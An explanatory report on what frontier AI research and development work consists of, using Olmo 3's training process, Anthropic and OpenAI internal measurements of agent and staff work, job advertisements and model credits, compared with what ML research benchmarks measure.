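# What frontier AI development work consists of, compared with machine learning research benchmarks

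## What are frontier AI development and research benchmarks?

Frontier AI development is the work of building and improving the most capable AI models. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their staff prepare data, run large groups of computers, test ideas, train and evaluate models, and decide what to try next.

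A research benchmark is a fixed set of machine learning research or engineering tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to measure how much of this kind of work AI agents can do. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it plan, run code and use other tools over many steps with little human help. Frontier AI labs want agents to take over much of their research. *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how OpenAI's researchers use agents, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

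### From data to release

Frontier labs publish little about how they build their best models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out. Some smaller projects publish nearly everything. In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released its Olmo 3 models with their training data, code and logs, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is not a frontier model. The team trained it on 1,024 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-training a general-purpose model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Olmo 3 is still a good example because the order of the steps is much the same.

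The first step is to collect data. Developers and data workers gather text, code and other material, remove duplicates, filter out unwanted content and put the rest into a standard format. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a model from June 2026, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by software). The Olmo 3 team wrote new tools to find duplicates among trillions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), converted academic PDFs into plain text, and worked out how much of each source to include. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens.

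A full-size training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers first test the recipe on small models. Many of these tests are ablations: small experiments that change one ingredient of a training recipe to measure its effect. They come with a measurement problem. Very small models often do no better than chance on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so a better recipe and a worse one can get the same score. Ettinger and colleagues therefore looked at how probable the small model found the correct answer, even when it could not produce that answer itself. Their measure, bits per byte, is

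bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

and a lower value is better. It can improve steadily while the ordinary test score stays at chance. The team also dropped tests whose results were too noisy to guide a decision. It worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

Next comes pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. It takes place on a cluster, which is many processors networked to work as one machine. Developers own their clusters or rent them from computing providers. A training run is one continuous job that trains a model on a cluster, and it can last minutes or months. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, so they can restart after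 a crash or test the model partway through.

The main part of Olmo 3's pre-training took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes and other engineering problems. Two short stages followed. In the first, which the team calls midtraining, the model trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers. The team did this twice in parallel, merged the resulting models and ran tests to decide which checkpoint to keep. In the second, which lasted about a day, the model trained on long documents.

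A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it needs post-training, the later stages of training, to become a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Each attempt needs an RL environment, which consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. Labs also pay people for examples, ratings, tasks and scoring guides, which are together called human data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, though synthetic data is reducing the labour.

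Post-training Olmo 3 took about nine days, much of it spent trying out settings. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times because, they explain, theory gives less guidance for post-training, especially for RL. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours testing and merging the results. A full set of trials for the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one lost to similar instability.

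Evaluation is part of each of these steps. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They test it with an evaluation harness, which is software that runs a model on tests and records and scores its answers. Product and engineering staff then combine the model with other components. ChatGPT, for example, joins several OpenAI models to a chat interface, web access and content filters. The company then deploys the system, either to outside users or only to its own employees, and must keep it running. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. After release, staff continue to collect feedback, fix faults and update the system.

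Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This figure covers applying a recipe that the team already had, but hardly any of the research that went into finding it.

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers, who described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and looking at the results. They came up with hypotheses quickly and spent much longer implementing them. OpenAI lists more steps for its own researchers, who usually aim to get an improvement into one of the company's core models. Someone has to design the improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate it into a core training run. A failure at any step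 can delay the rest. OpenAI therefore uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### What a research benchmark contains

A benchmark task has to be small enough to assign as a single unit and clear enough for a program to score. *AutoLab*, a 2026 benchmark, has a typical format. Each task includes an objective, a working but deliberately poor starting program, an expert's solution for comparison, a time limit and an automatic checker, according to *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study that used 36 of the tasks.

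An invented example shows how the parts fit together. An agent receives a script that trains a small image classifier to 94% accuracy in 40 minutes on one GPU. It has five hours to make the training as fast as it can without losing accuracy. An expert's version takes 12 minutes. When the time is up, a checker runs the agent's script, confirms the accuracy and measures the training time *t* in minutes. The score is the share of the expert's improvement that the agent achieved:

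score = (40 − *t*) ÷ (40 − 12)

An agent that cuts the time to 19 minutes scores 21 ÷ 28, or 0.75. An agent that matches the expert scores 1, and one that beats the expert scores more.

Such a task is useful because anyone with the files can repeat it. *Beyond Final Scores* compared seven models on all 36 tasks, with three attempts per model at each task (756 in total), using the same software and rules. Nobody can do that with a lab's real projects, which happen once, on private code, with goals that may change halfway through. But the conditions that allow a fair comparison also remove part of the work. In the classifier example, somebody has already decided that training speed is worth improving, chosen the dataset and defined success.

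### Why people read the scores as a sign of automation

Many forecasters want to know when AI will fully automate AI research, because they expect progress to accelerate sharply at that point, in what they call an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that there has been little direct evidence of how near that point is, so forecasters extend the trends they can measure. The essay *Situational Awareness* took "effective compute", roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and projected it five years ahead to a level that its author judged sufficient for an automated researcher. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses benchmark tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The scenario *AI 2027* extended that trend to predict when AI would become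 a "superhuman coder".

Benchmark scores are reasonable evidence of whether AI could automate AI research. If agents cannot speed up a small training script, they are unlikely to be running a lab's research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat capability tests as leading indicators, which may show whether AI could automate the work before anyone relies on it in practice. They are more cautious about inferring real productivity from scores, since fitting a tool into an organisation brings its own difficulties. They also observe that current benchmarks mostly concern software engineering and include little on coming up with research ideas or choosing between them.

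Epoch AI similarly contrasts fine-tuning a small, old language model such as GPT-2 with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success. A forecaster who extends a trend in the first kind of task risks "streetlighting", which means studying whatever is easiest to measure. Judging how serious this risk is requires a list of what frontier AI development includes.

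### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. For the United States, their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. It is too coarse for this subject, because it has to cover the whole economy and can hardly go into detail about a small, new profession. The closest occupation to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would fit almost anything an AI engineer does.

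In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a more detailed list covering only AI research and development, with more than sixty tasks in six phases. It appeared in a newsletter that, according to Epoch AI, carries its authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. The table gives OpenAI's summary of the phases, with an example of each from the work on Olmo 3.

| Phase | What it covers | Illustration from Olmo 3 |
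|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing which midtraining checkpoint to keep |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning how to test data sources singly and then in a mix |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing tools to remove duplicates from trillions of tokens |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Restarting pre-training after a crash |
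| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside | Finding out which tests are informative for small models |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the technical report |

The tasks are grouped by phase, meaning what staff are doing at any point in a model's development. Grouping them by stage of development from raw data to release, with headings such as pre-training and post-training, was considered but rejected. A task like writing code for experiments would have appeared under every heading, while other tasks would have fit under none.

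Each phase divides further. The Run phase has three parts. Monitoring runs means watching training, RL and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting a run back on course. Hardware infrastructure operations keep large clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults. Inference reliability engineering does the same for the service that answers users' requests. Each part consists of individual tasks, which are split further if AI might automate one portion much earlier than another. Tasks that depend on "taste", such as judging whether a post-training recipe deserves a larger run, are covered in more detail because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them.

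Other organisations began using the work within months. OpenAI has sorted its agents' output by the six phases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has reported on its own work using the 0-to-5 automation scale that accompanies the list.

The list is still based only on a literature review and brainstorming, not on observing a lab at work, and the paper asks readers to report missing or badly described tasks. The paper also acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like today's human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not include them.

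Epoch AI's list also doesn't include work shares. A work share is the fraction of a lab's work that a kind of task makes up, and it means little without its unit, which may be staff time, number of tasks, headcount, agent tokens or compute. For example, pre-training took 47 of Olmo 3's 56 days on the cluster, but that doesn't show how many hours people spent on it compared with preparing data or comparing small experiments. Similarly, a phase with many entries in Epoch AI's list doesn't necessarily take more staff time than a phase with few.

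Benchmarks draw their tasks from a source population, a body of existing work such as competitions, published papers or small open codebases. The kinds of tasks that are common there are not necessarily common inside a frontier lab. A high score is good evidence that AI can do a lab's work only to the extent that the benchmark's tasks resemble that work.

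## How is the work divided, by the labs' own measurements?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured the work inside their research organisations. Anthropic has counted tasks, surveyed staff and analysed calendars, while OpenAI has sorted its agents' output by kind of work. Their figures are hard to compare because the same week's work divides differently when measured in hours, tasks, tokens or computing time.

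### How the unit changes the answer

In a hypothetical week, a researcher works 40 hours and completes 20 tasks. The researcher's agents write 10 million tokens, and the experiments use 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Kind of work | Staff time | Tasks | Agent tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 hours (25%) | 10 (50%) | 6 million (60%) | 200 GPU-hours (2%) |
| Running training | 6 hours (15%) | 4 (20%) | 3 million (30%) | 9,500 GPU-hours (95%) |
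| Analysing results | 10 hours (25%) | 5 (25%) | 0.9 million (9%) | 300 GPU-hours (3%) |
| Deciding what to do next | 14 hours (35%) | 1 (5%) | 0.1 million (1%) | None (0%) |

Deciding what to do next takes more of the researcher's time than any other part of the work, but it is the smallest part by every other measure. A three-hour meeting may settle one question and lead to one sentence of instructions, whereas a program can run to thousands of lines. Training uses nearly all the compute, though the researcher checks on it only occasionally.

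A task's share of staff time can also fall while its share of agent tokens rises. Suppose a better agent cuts the researcher's coding time from 10 hours to 4 while writing twice as many tokens of code, and the researcher spends the 6 hours saved on deciding what to do next. Coding falls from 25% to 10% of staff time but rises from 60% to 75% of agent tokens. Someone who saw only the token figures might think that researchers now spent more of their week on code. OpenAI expects a similar change in real research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a larger share of researchers' effort as automation progresses.

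Compute shares can change within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a new model, Astra, after early evidence that it might be highly capable at hacking. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of these GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Researchers had apparently moved some training and experiments to other models, so they may have been doing much the same kind of work as before.

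For reasons like these, no single unit is enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes tracking both how researchers allocate their time and the capital share of research spending, which is the part that goes to things like computing instead of staff.

### Anthropic's count of tasks

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of AI research and development is done by AI. The index is one of three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two concern agent oversight and compute allocation.

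To estimate AI's part in the work, Anthropic first listed the tasks involved. For each week of July, it randomly sampled 20% of the staff in the departments that develop models. A Claude agent then reconstructed each person's week from documents and workplace chat messages on Slack. This produced about 15,000 tasks, which Anthropic grouped into 542 "nodes", or kinds of task.

The random sample is a strength because people who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to reply to a voluntary survey. Starting from a person's whole week also includes work they did without an agent, which a log of agent use would leave out.

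However, the agent can only reconstruct work that left a written trace. A researcher who spends a morning thinking about why an experiment failed and then discusses it with a colleague may leave only a short message announcing the next experiment, while an engineer who changes code and comments on it all day leaves a much fuller record. The method therefore probably undercounts thinking and conversation, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much. A sample of staff would also leave out work the lab buys from outside, such as training examples written by contractors.

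Tasks also vary greatly in size. Restarting a crashed program and designing a month of experiments could each count as one task. The total also depends on how finely the agent splits up a week. One engineer's work on a broken training run might appear as a single repair or as six checks and restarts. The number of tasks in a node can't be converted into a share of staff time unless each task is weighted by the hours it took. Using a model to sort the tasks could introduce further error, because it might split coding, which leaves detailed records, more finely than planning.

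Outsiders have had limited means of checking figures like these. In October 2026 METR, with a high level of access to Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot retrace how it reached them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams and have them monitor measurements including the index.

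### What OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents

OpenAI measured a different part of the work. For its September 2026 report, it used Epoch AI's six phases to sort the tokens that coding agents produced for its research organisation. OpenAI found that every category grew between January and August, including research and infrastructure code, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and monitoring runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

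The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) gives token figures for eight categories. The newspaper says they come from comparing early August with late January, but it is unclear whether they are the August totals or the increases since January. The shares below are fractions of the sum of all eight figures, about 539,000 tokens.

| Kind of work | Agent tokens per researcher per day | Share of these tokens |
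|---|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 198,200 | 37% |
| Technical help and review | 158,800 | 29% |
| Launching, monitoring and debugging runs | 133,100 | 25% |
| Analysing experiment results | 40,200 | 7% |
| Planning research and experiments | 5,100 | 1% |
| Deciding what to focus on | 2,300 | 0.4% |
| Decisions about computing and staffing | 1,500 | 0.3% |
| Deciding whether to continue or stop work | 200 | 0.04% |

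Technical help and running experiments together account for more than half of these tokens. Writing new code is well under half of what the agents do, even by a measure that favours code. The newspaper gives no figures for building datasets or communicating findings, which are also on Epoch AI's list, so each category's share of all agent tokens may be smaller than its share of these tokens.

The tiny figures for decisions are weak evidence of how much time people spend deciding. A decision to stop a project can fit into two hundred tokens, roughly a paragraph of English. The figures also cover only work that involved an agent. OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

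Some of the growth in agent tokens comes from help that colleagues used to give each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers needed this help before agents could provide it, but a count of agent tokens at the time would have included little of it.

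The averages also depend on who is in the research organisation and how heavily each person uses agents. OpenAI uses "researcher" broadly, so "tokens per researcher" doesn't describe a typical scientist. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent output and other model computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, about 12 times as much. Heavy users therefore affect the token mix far more than everyone else. If they mostly run large numbers of coding agents in parallel, coding will look like a larger part of the organisation's work than it is for most of its members. The data cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change so quickly.

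Coding-agent use is growing fast enough to make any breakdown of it go out of date. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, each month's use is about as large as all earlier months combined, so a new habit among researchers could soon make up most of the total.

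### What Anthropic's staff use Claude for

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and examined records from Claude Code, its coding agent. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). The sample was not random, because the company recruited people through internal channels and by contacting them directly.

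Debugging was the most common daily coding use of Claude in the survey, reported by 55% of respondents. Daily use was 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for implementing new features. The same person can appear in all three groups, and someone who asks Claude about one error each morning counts as much as someone who debugs with it all day.

Staff used AI less often for high-level design, data science and front-end development (building the parts of software that users see). Anthropic suggests that people tend to keep design and planning for themselves, whereas data science and front-end work are probably less common at the company. The survey question cannot show whether low AI use means that a task is rare or that staff prefer to do it without AI.

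In the interviews, staff said they were more willing to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, repetitive or low-stakes. They kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One engineer usually didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another cited the time it would take to explain how a team's code worked as a reason not to delegate. Records of agent use will therefore miss many quick jobs as well as many difficult decisions.

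Those records also include work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as extra tests, documentation and interactive charts. Employees estimated that it made up 27% of their work with Claude. Of Claude Code tasks, 8.6% fixed small annoyances that people would typically have put off. An agent's workload therefore partly adds to what staff did before, and its mix of tasks may differ from theirs.

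The mix of work given to Claude Code also changed over six months. Implementing new features grew from 14% to 37% of its use, and designing or planning code from 1% to 10%. The 10% doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that planning is a minimal fraction, because Anthropic's category includes planning how to write a piece of software, while OpenAI's finding concerns high-level planning, such as what research to do. The units also differ, since a planning task can count as much as a coding task while producing far fewer tokens.

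### Where people's time goes

None of the figures above is a share of staff time. *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 report, treats that separately and divides its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include how researchers allocate their time, agent usage, and the size of that usage relative to labour costs. Outputs include code changes and the number of experiments. Separating inputs from outputs helps to avoid the common mistake of concluding from a lab's increased code output that its staff spend more time coding.

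In Anthropic's 2025 survey, people reported that using Claude somewhat reduced the time they spent on almost every kind of task and considerably increased how much they produced. Some spent more time, often because they had to clean up code that Claude had written. Anthropic could not tell whether people used the time they saved for more engineering, for checking Claude's output or for something other than work. Because people answered from memory, even the direction of the change in time spent is less certain than it would be with a time log.

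Anthropic studied its workforce again in October 2026. The study drew on personnel records, agent logs, calendars, Slack threads, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

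OpenAI measured 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. Agents would account for about 76% of combined agent and human hours in OpenAI's research organisation and 95% in Anthropic's, so a breakdown of those combined hours would mostly describe the agents' work. The two companies may also count agent hours differently, and neither figure means that an agent achieves as much in an hour as a person.

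Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by doing more "meta-work", such as building tools that show what a group of agents is doing. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. The summary's key points give no unit, so this may not be a share of hours.

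Calendars measure time more directly. The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The figure covers the whole company, including sales and other staff who don't develop models, and it doesn't separate meetings about research or infrastructure from meetings about other matters. Still, it is evidence that coordination takes time that a count of code or tokens would leave out.

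### Where the measurements agree

Much of the work at both companies is coding, and much of that coding is getting existing systems to work. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude in Anthropic's survey, followed by reading existing code. A year later, technical help and running experiments made up over half of the OpenAI tokens in the table above. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different methods at different companies. However, both are biased toward this kind of work because they looked at what people did with AI, and agents are especially useful for finding errors that a test can confirm.

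The companies also agree that people keep most high-level decisions. Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that they preferred this, and OpenAI's researchers still handed over very little high-level planning in August 2026. This work barely shows up in agent tokens, but it could be a large and growing part of the working week. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of people's time, and the rise in meetings and meta-work at Anthropic fits that expectation.

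## What do job advertisements, credits and staff accounts show?

The measurements above cover two companies and include only what those companies chose to publish. Outsiders can also look at labs' job advertisements, the credits that sometimes accompany a new model, and what employees write about their work. These sources cover more labs and describe duties that leave little trace in agent logs, but they don't show what share of the work each duty makes up.

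### Who the labs are trying to hire

Most open jobs at frontier labs are outside research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. The largest category at both companies was selling AI and helping customers adopt it, at 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

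On April 23, 2026, Anthropic's careers page, *Join our team*, listed 67 jobs in research and closely related engineering. On October 24, OpenAI's careers page listed 795 open jobs, of which 71 were on teams that research, train or test models, collect data for them, or run the clusters and software used for training. The table sorts these advertisements by title and team, and leaves out OpenAI's product, inference, chip and data-centre teams.

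| Kind of work | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, misuse and effects on society | 17 | 20 |
| RL, post-training and human data | 14 | 15 |
| Computing systems and research tools | 10 | 18 |
| Pre-training and its data | 7 | 6 |
| Other or unspecified research | 8 | 12 |
| Fellowships and education | 11 | Not counted |
| Total | 67 | 71 |

Some of the sorting required judgement. For example, the two advertisements for OpenAI's Training team count as pre-training, although the team may also work on later stages. Anthropic lists most of its inference engineers under a separate heading, and including them would raise its figure for computing systems.

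Anthropic and OpenAI each had at least twice as many advertisements for RL, post-training and human data as for pre-training. None of Anthropic's 67 job titles mentions evaluation, and only one of OpenAI's 71 does. But the full descriptions show that people in many of these jobs build tests, so counting titles can miss work that is spread across teams.

One page of Google DeepMind's job board in April 2026 listed 18 openings for research scientists and engineers. Five of the titles mentioned robotics and only one mentioned post-training. Google still has to train its Gemini models, so the list is a poor guide to what most of its researchers do.

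Chinese companies advertise much of the same infrastructure work. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six of these companies. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia GPUs. MiniMax wanted someone to help build its own data centres and keep several core systems reliable. DeepSeek advertised for a data-centre operator in Inner Mongolia and an engineer to build an "agent harness", the software that connects a model to its tools.

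### What the jobs involve

Full job descriptions are more useful than titles because they list duties. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes a job on the team that pre-trains the company's production models. The engineer debugs problems that may lie in the hardware, the network, the training itself or the evaluation software. The engineer also builds monitoring dashboards, designs experiments to make training more efficient, adds features to the training code, and documents what the team has learned. During a model launch, the engineer is on call and may have to work evenings and weekends.

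Anthropic is advertising for someone who would ideally split their time about equally between research and engineering, and it warns that the work is "highly operational". The 50/50 split describes a suitable applicant's preferences, so it is weak evidence of how the team divides its hours. The listed duties are better evidence. They span most of Epoch AI's six phases, and the person may move between phases from day to day, depending on what the production model needs.

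Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) describes a job supporting the researchers who fine-tune Claude. Anthropic gives six representative projects:

- measuring where the RL system spends its time, to find possible improvements
- building a system that regularly launches test jobs, so that the team finds faults early
- adapting the fine-tuning software to new model architectures
- finding and removing delays caused by a lock in Python that makes parts of a program wait for each other
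- working out why training runs slow down after a certain number of steps, and fixing it
- writing a fast and stable version of a new training algorithm

Four of the six examples are about speed or faults in existing software. Only the last starts from a new research idea, which another researcher has already proposed and the engineer has to make work at full scale. These are only examples, though, and Anthropic may have chosen them to attract software engineers.

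OpenAI splits similar work among several teams. The *Training Performance Engineer* works on a team whose software runs everything from early experiments to the largest training runs. That team works on moving data quickly, saving checkpoints and keeping a run going when parts of the system fail. The *Software Engineer, Hardware Health* works on a team that detects and repairs faults in processors and networks, then confirms that the repairs worked. The *Full-Stack Software Engineer, Compute Foundations* builds web tools that provide information about the company's supercomputers, for a team that brings new clusters into service and investigates why computing jobs fail. None of these roles requires inventing a new way to train a model, but the researchers who do that depend heavily on this work.

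Eight of OpenAI's 71 advertisements were for programme managers, whose job is to coordinate work, including one for data acquisition and one for human data campaigns. The *Research Program Manager* advertisement describes a person who joins a research team and helps turn its goals into coordinated work across model training, safety and infrastructure.

Other advertisements are for work that has developed around agents, including the automation of AI research itself. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* is a job on a team that designs training environments in which models attempt long, difficult tasks in very realistic settings. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is a job on the company's Recursive Self-Improvement team, which automates OpenAI's own research. Its staff design evaluations and train models in the abilities they still lack for this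 work.

Job titles are a poor guide to how much research a person does. In April, Anthropic advertised for a "Machine Learning Systems Engineer, RL Engineering". By August, it was advertising for a "Research Engineer, RL Engineering" in the same three cities. The description still called the successful applicant an ML Systems Engineer, so it appears to be the same job. An older Anthropic careers page, *Join the team*, says that everyone hired for research or engineering has the title "Member of Technical Staff". Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants that the company's engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. Recruiters have reason to make both jobs sound attractive, but the duties listed for Pretraining Scaling are consistent with the claim.

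### Why vacancies differ from existing work

A company advertises the jobs it wants to fill, which may be very different from the jobs it already has. Suppose a lab with 900 researchers and 100 salespeople wants to double its sales staff and replace 45 researchers who have left. Research would make up 31% of its advertised jobs but 90% of its current staff. So OpenAI's 7% doesn't mean that few of its employees do research.

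The number of advertisements can also differ from the number of hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. Two of Anthropic's 67 entries in April were only invitations to express interest. The RL Engineering advertisement first appeared in October 2025 and was still open in August 2026, with no deadline. That could mean one vacancy that is hard to fill or a team that hires continuously.

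*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* gives an earlier example of how hard it is to interpret a small number. OpenAI then had ten named research teams but only seven research postings. The newsletter considers three explanations: the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or it had moved on from research to products. The newsletter favours the last because OpenAI also had 31 open product-engineering roles. But a company can expand its products without reducing its research, and famous researchers are unlikely to need a public advertisement to find a job.

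Job advertisements probably overstate the amount of some work because the skills it needs are scarce. If a lab can easily find people to write ordinary software but struggles to find anyone who can repair a failing cluster, the cluster job stays on its website longer, and a snapshot is more likely to include it. Experience requirements also vary by country. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs required an average of 5.5 years of experience at American labs and 1.6 at Chinese labs, or 3.4 among the Chinese advertisements that gave a figure. Differences between two labs' advertisements may therefore come from their local labour markets, even when the work is the same.

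Job advertisements are more informative when a company grows quickly, because new hires soon make up much of the staff. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who saw OpenAI grow from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year. At least two-thirds of the final staff must have joined during that period. A reader would learn a good deal about the resulting company from that period's advertisements, but not how many people each one brought in.

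### Credits for building a model

Credits cover people who already work at a lab. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's account of what was then its best model, is unusual in naming contributors by role. One of its pre-training roles is "training run babysitting", which means watching a run and dealing with problems. The report also describes infrastructure as a central challenge of the project. OpenAI needed training methods that behaved predictably at different scales, so that it could forecast the full run's performance from small runs.

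Hou (2023), in *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4*, counted 815 role entries for 284 people, an average of nearly three each. Evaluation and the analysis of results had especially many entries, which helps correct the impression given by the job advertisements, where evaluation barely appears. However, the number may be so high because someone who wrote a few test questions can receive an evaluation credit, just like someone who ran the tests for months.

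OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* lists similar credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Five of the listed roles show how the work overlapped.

| Role in the GPT-4V credits | Names |
|---|---|
| Deployment, alignment and post-training research | 18 |
| Training run babysitting | 9 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 5 |
| Hardware correctness | 4 |
| Alignment data | 3 |

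Babysitting, cluster scaling and hardware correctness together have 18 entries, as many as post-training research. The 39 entries in the table belong to 34 people, because some are listed more than once. Reiichiro Nakano and Raul Puri, for example, appear under both post-training research and babysitting, and Trevor Cai appears under both babysitting and hardware correctness. At least some of the people who kept the runs going were also researchers, so dividing staff into "researchers" and "operators" would misrepresent the project.

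These credits don't list hours either, and they leave out unsuccessful projects, which may have taken up much of the same people's year.

OpenAI arranged the credits differently for o1, a later model that it trained to reason before answering. It divided the people in reasoning research into 21 foundational contributors, seven leaders and a longer list of core contributors. Because these groups rank people by importance to the project, readers can no longer tell who designed the training method, who built the environments and who dealt with failing runs. Counting the names would roughly indicate the size of the team but give very little information about its mix of work.

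### What staff say about the work

French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and published his reflections soon after leaving. According to *Calvin’s reflections on OpenAI*, a blog post that quotes them, he placed the training of large models on a spectrum from "experimentation" to "engineering". In his account, most ideas started as small experiments, as they did for Olmo 3. He also called OpenAI's infrastructure "nascent" and noted that many of its engineers came from Meta, which helps to explain why the company advertises so many infrastructure jobs and why experience at a large internet company is valuable there.

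His own work was closer to products than to pre-training. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he took part in the seven-week sprint that produced the coding assistant Codex. His account is therefore strongest on how OpenAI builds software, and what he says about pre-training mostly describes other people's work.

*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, an unsigned summary of a discussion among OpenAI staff, dates the start of the GPT-4.5 project to about two years before the launch. OpenAI started then partly because it expected to get a much larger cluster, and much of the time went into preparation. Amin Tootoonchian, who had also been one of the nine GPT-4V babysitters, was responsible for systems and networks. An unsigned summary is weak support for any exact figure, but long preparation is plausible for a run that a lab can't afford to repeat.

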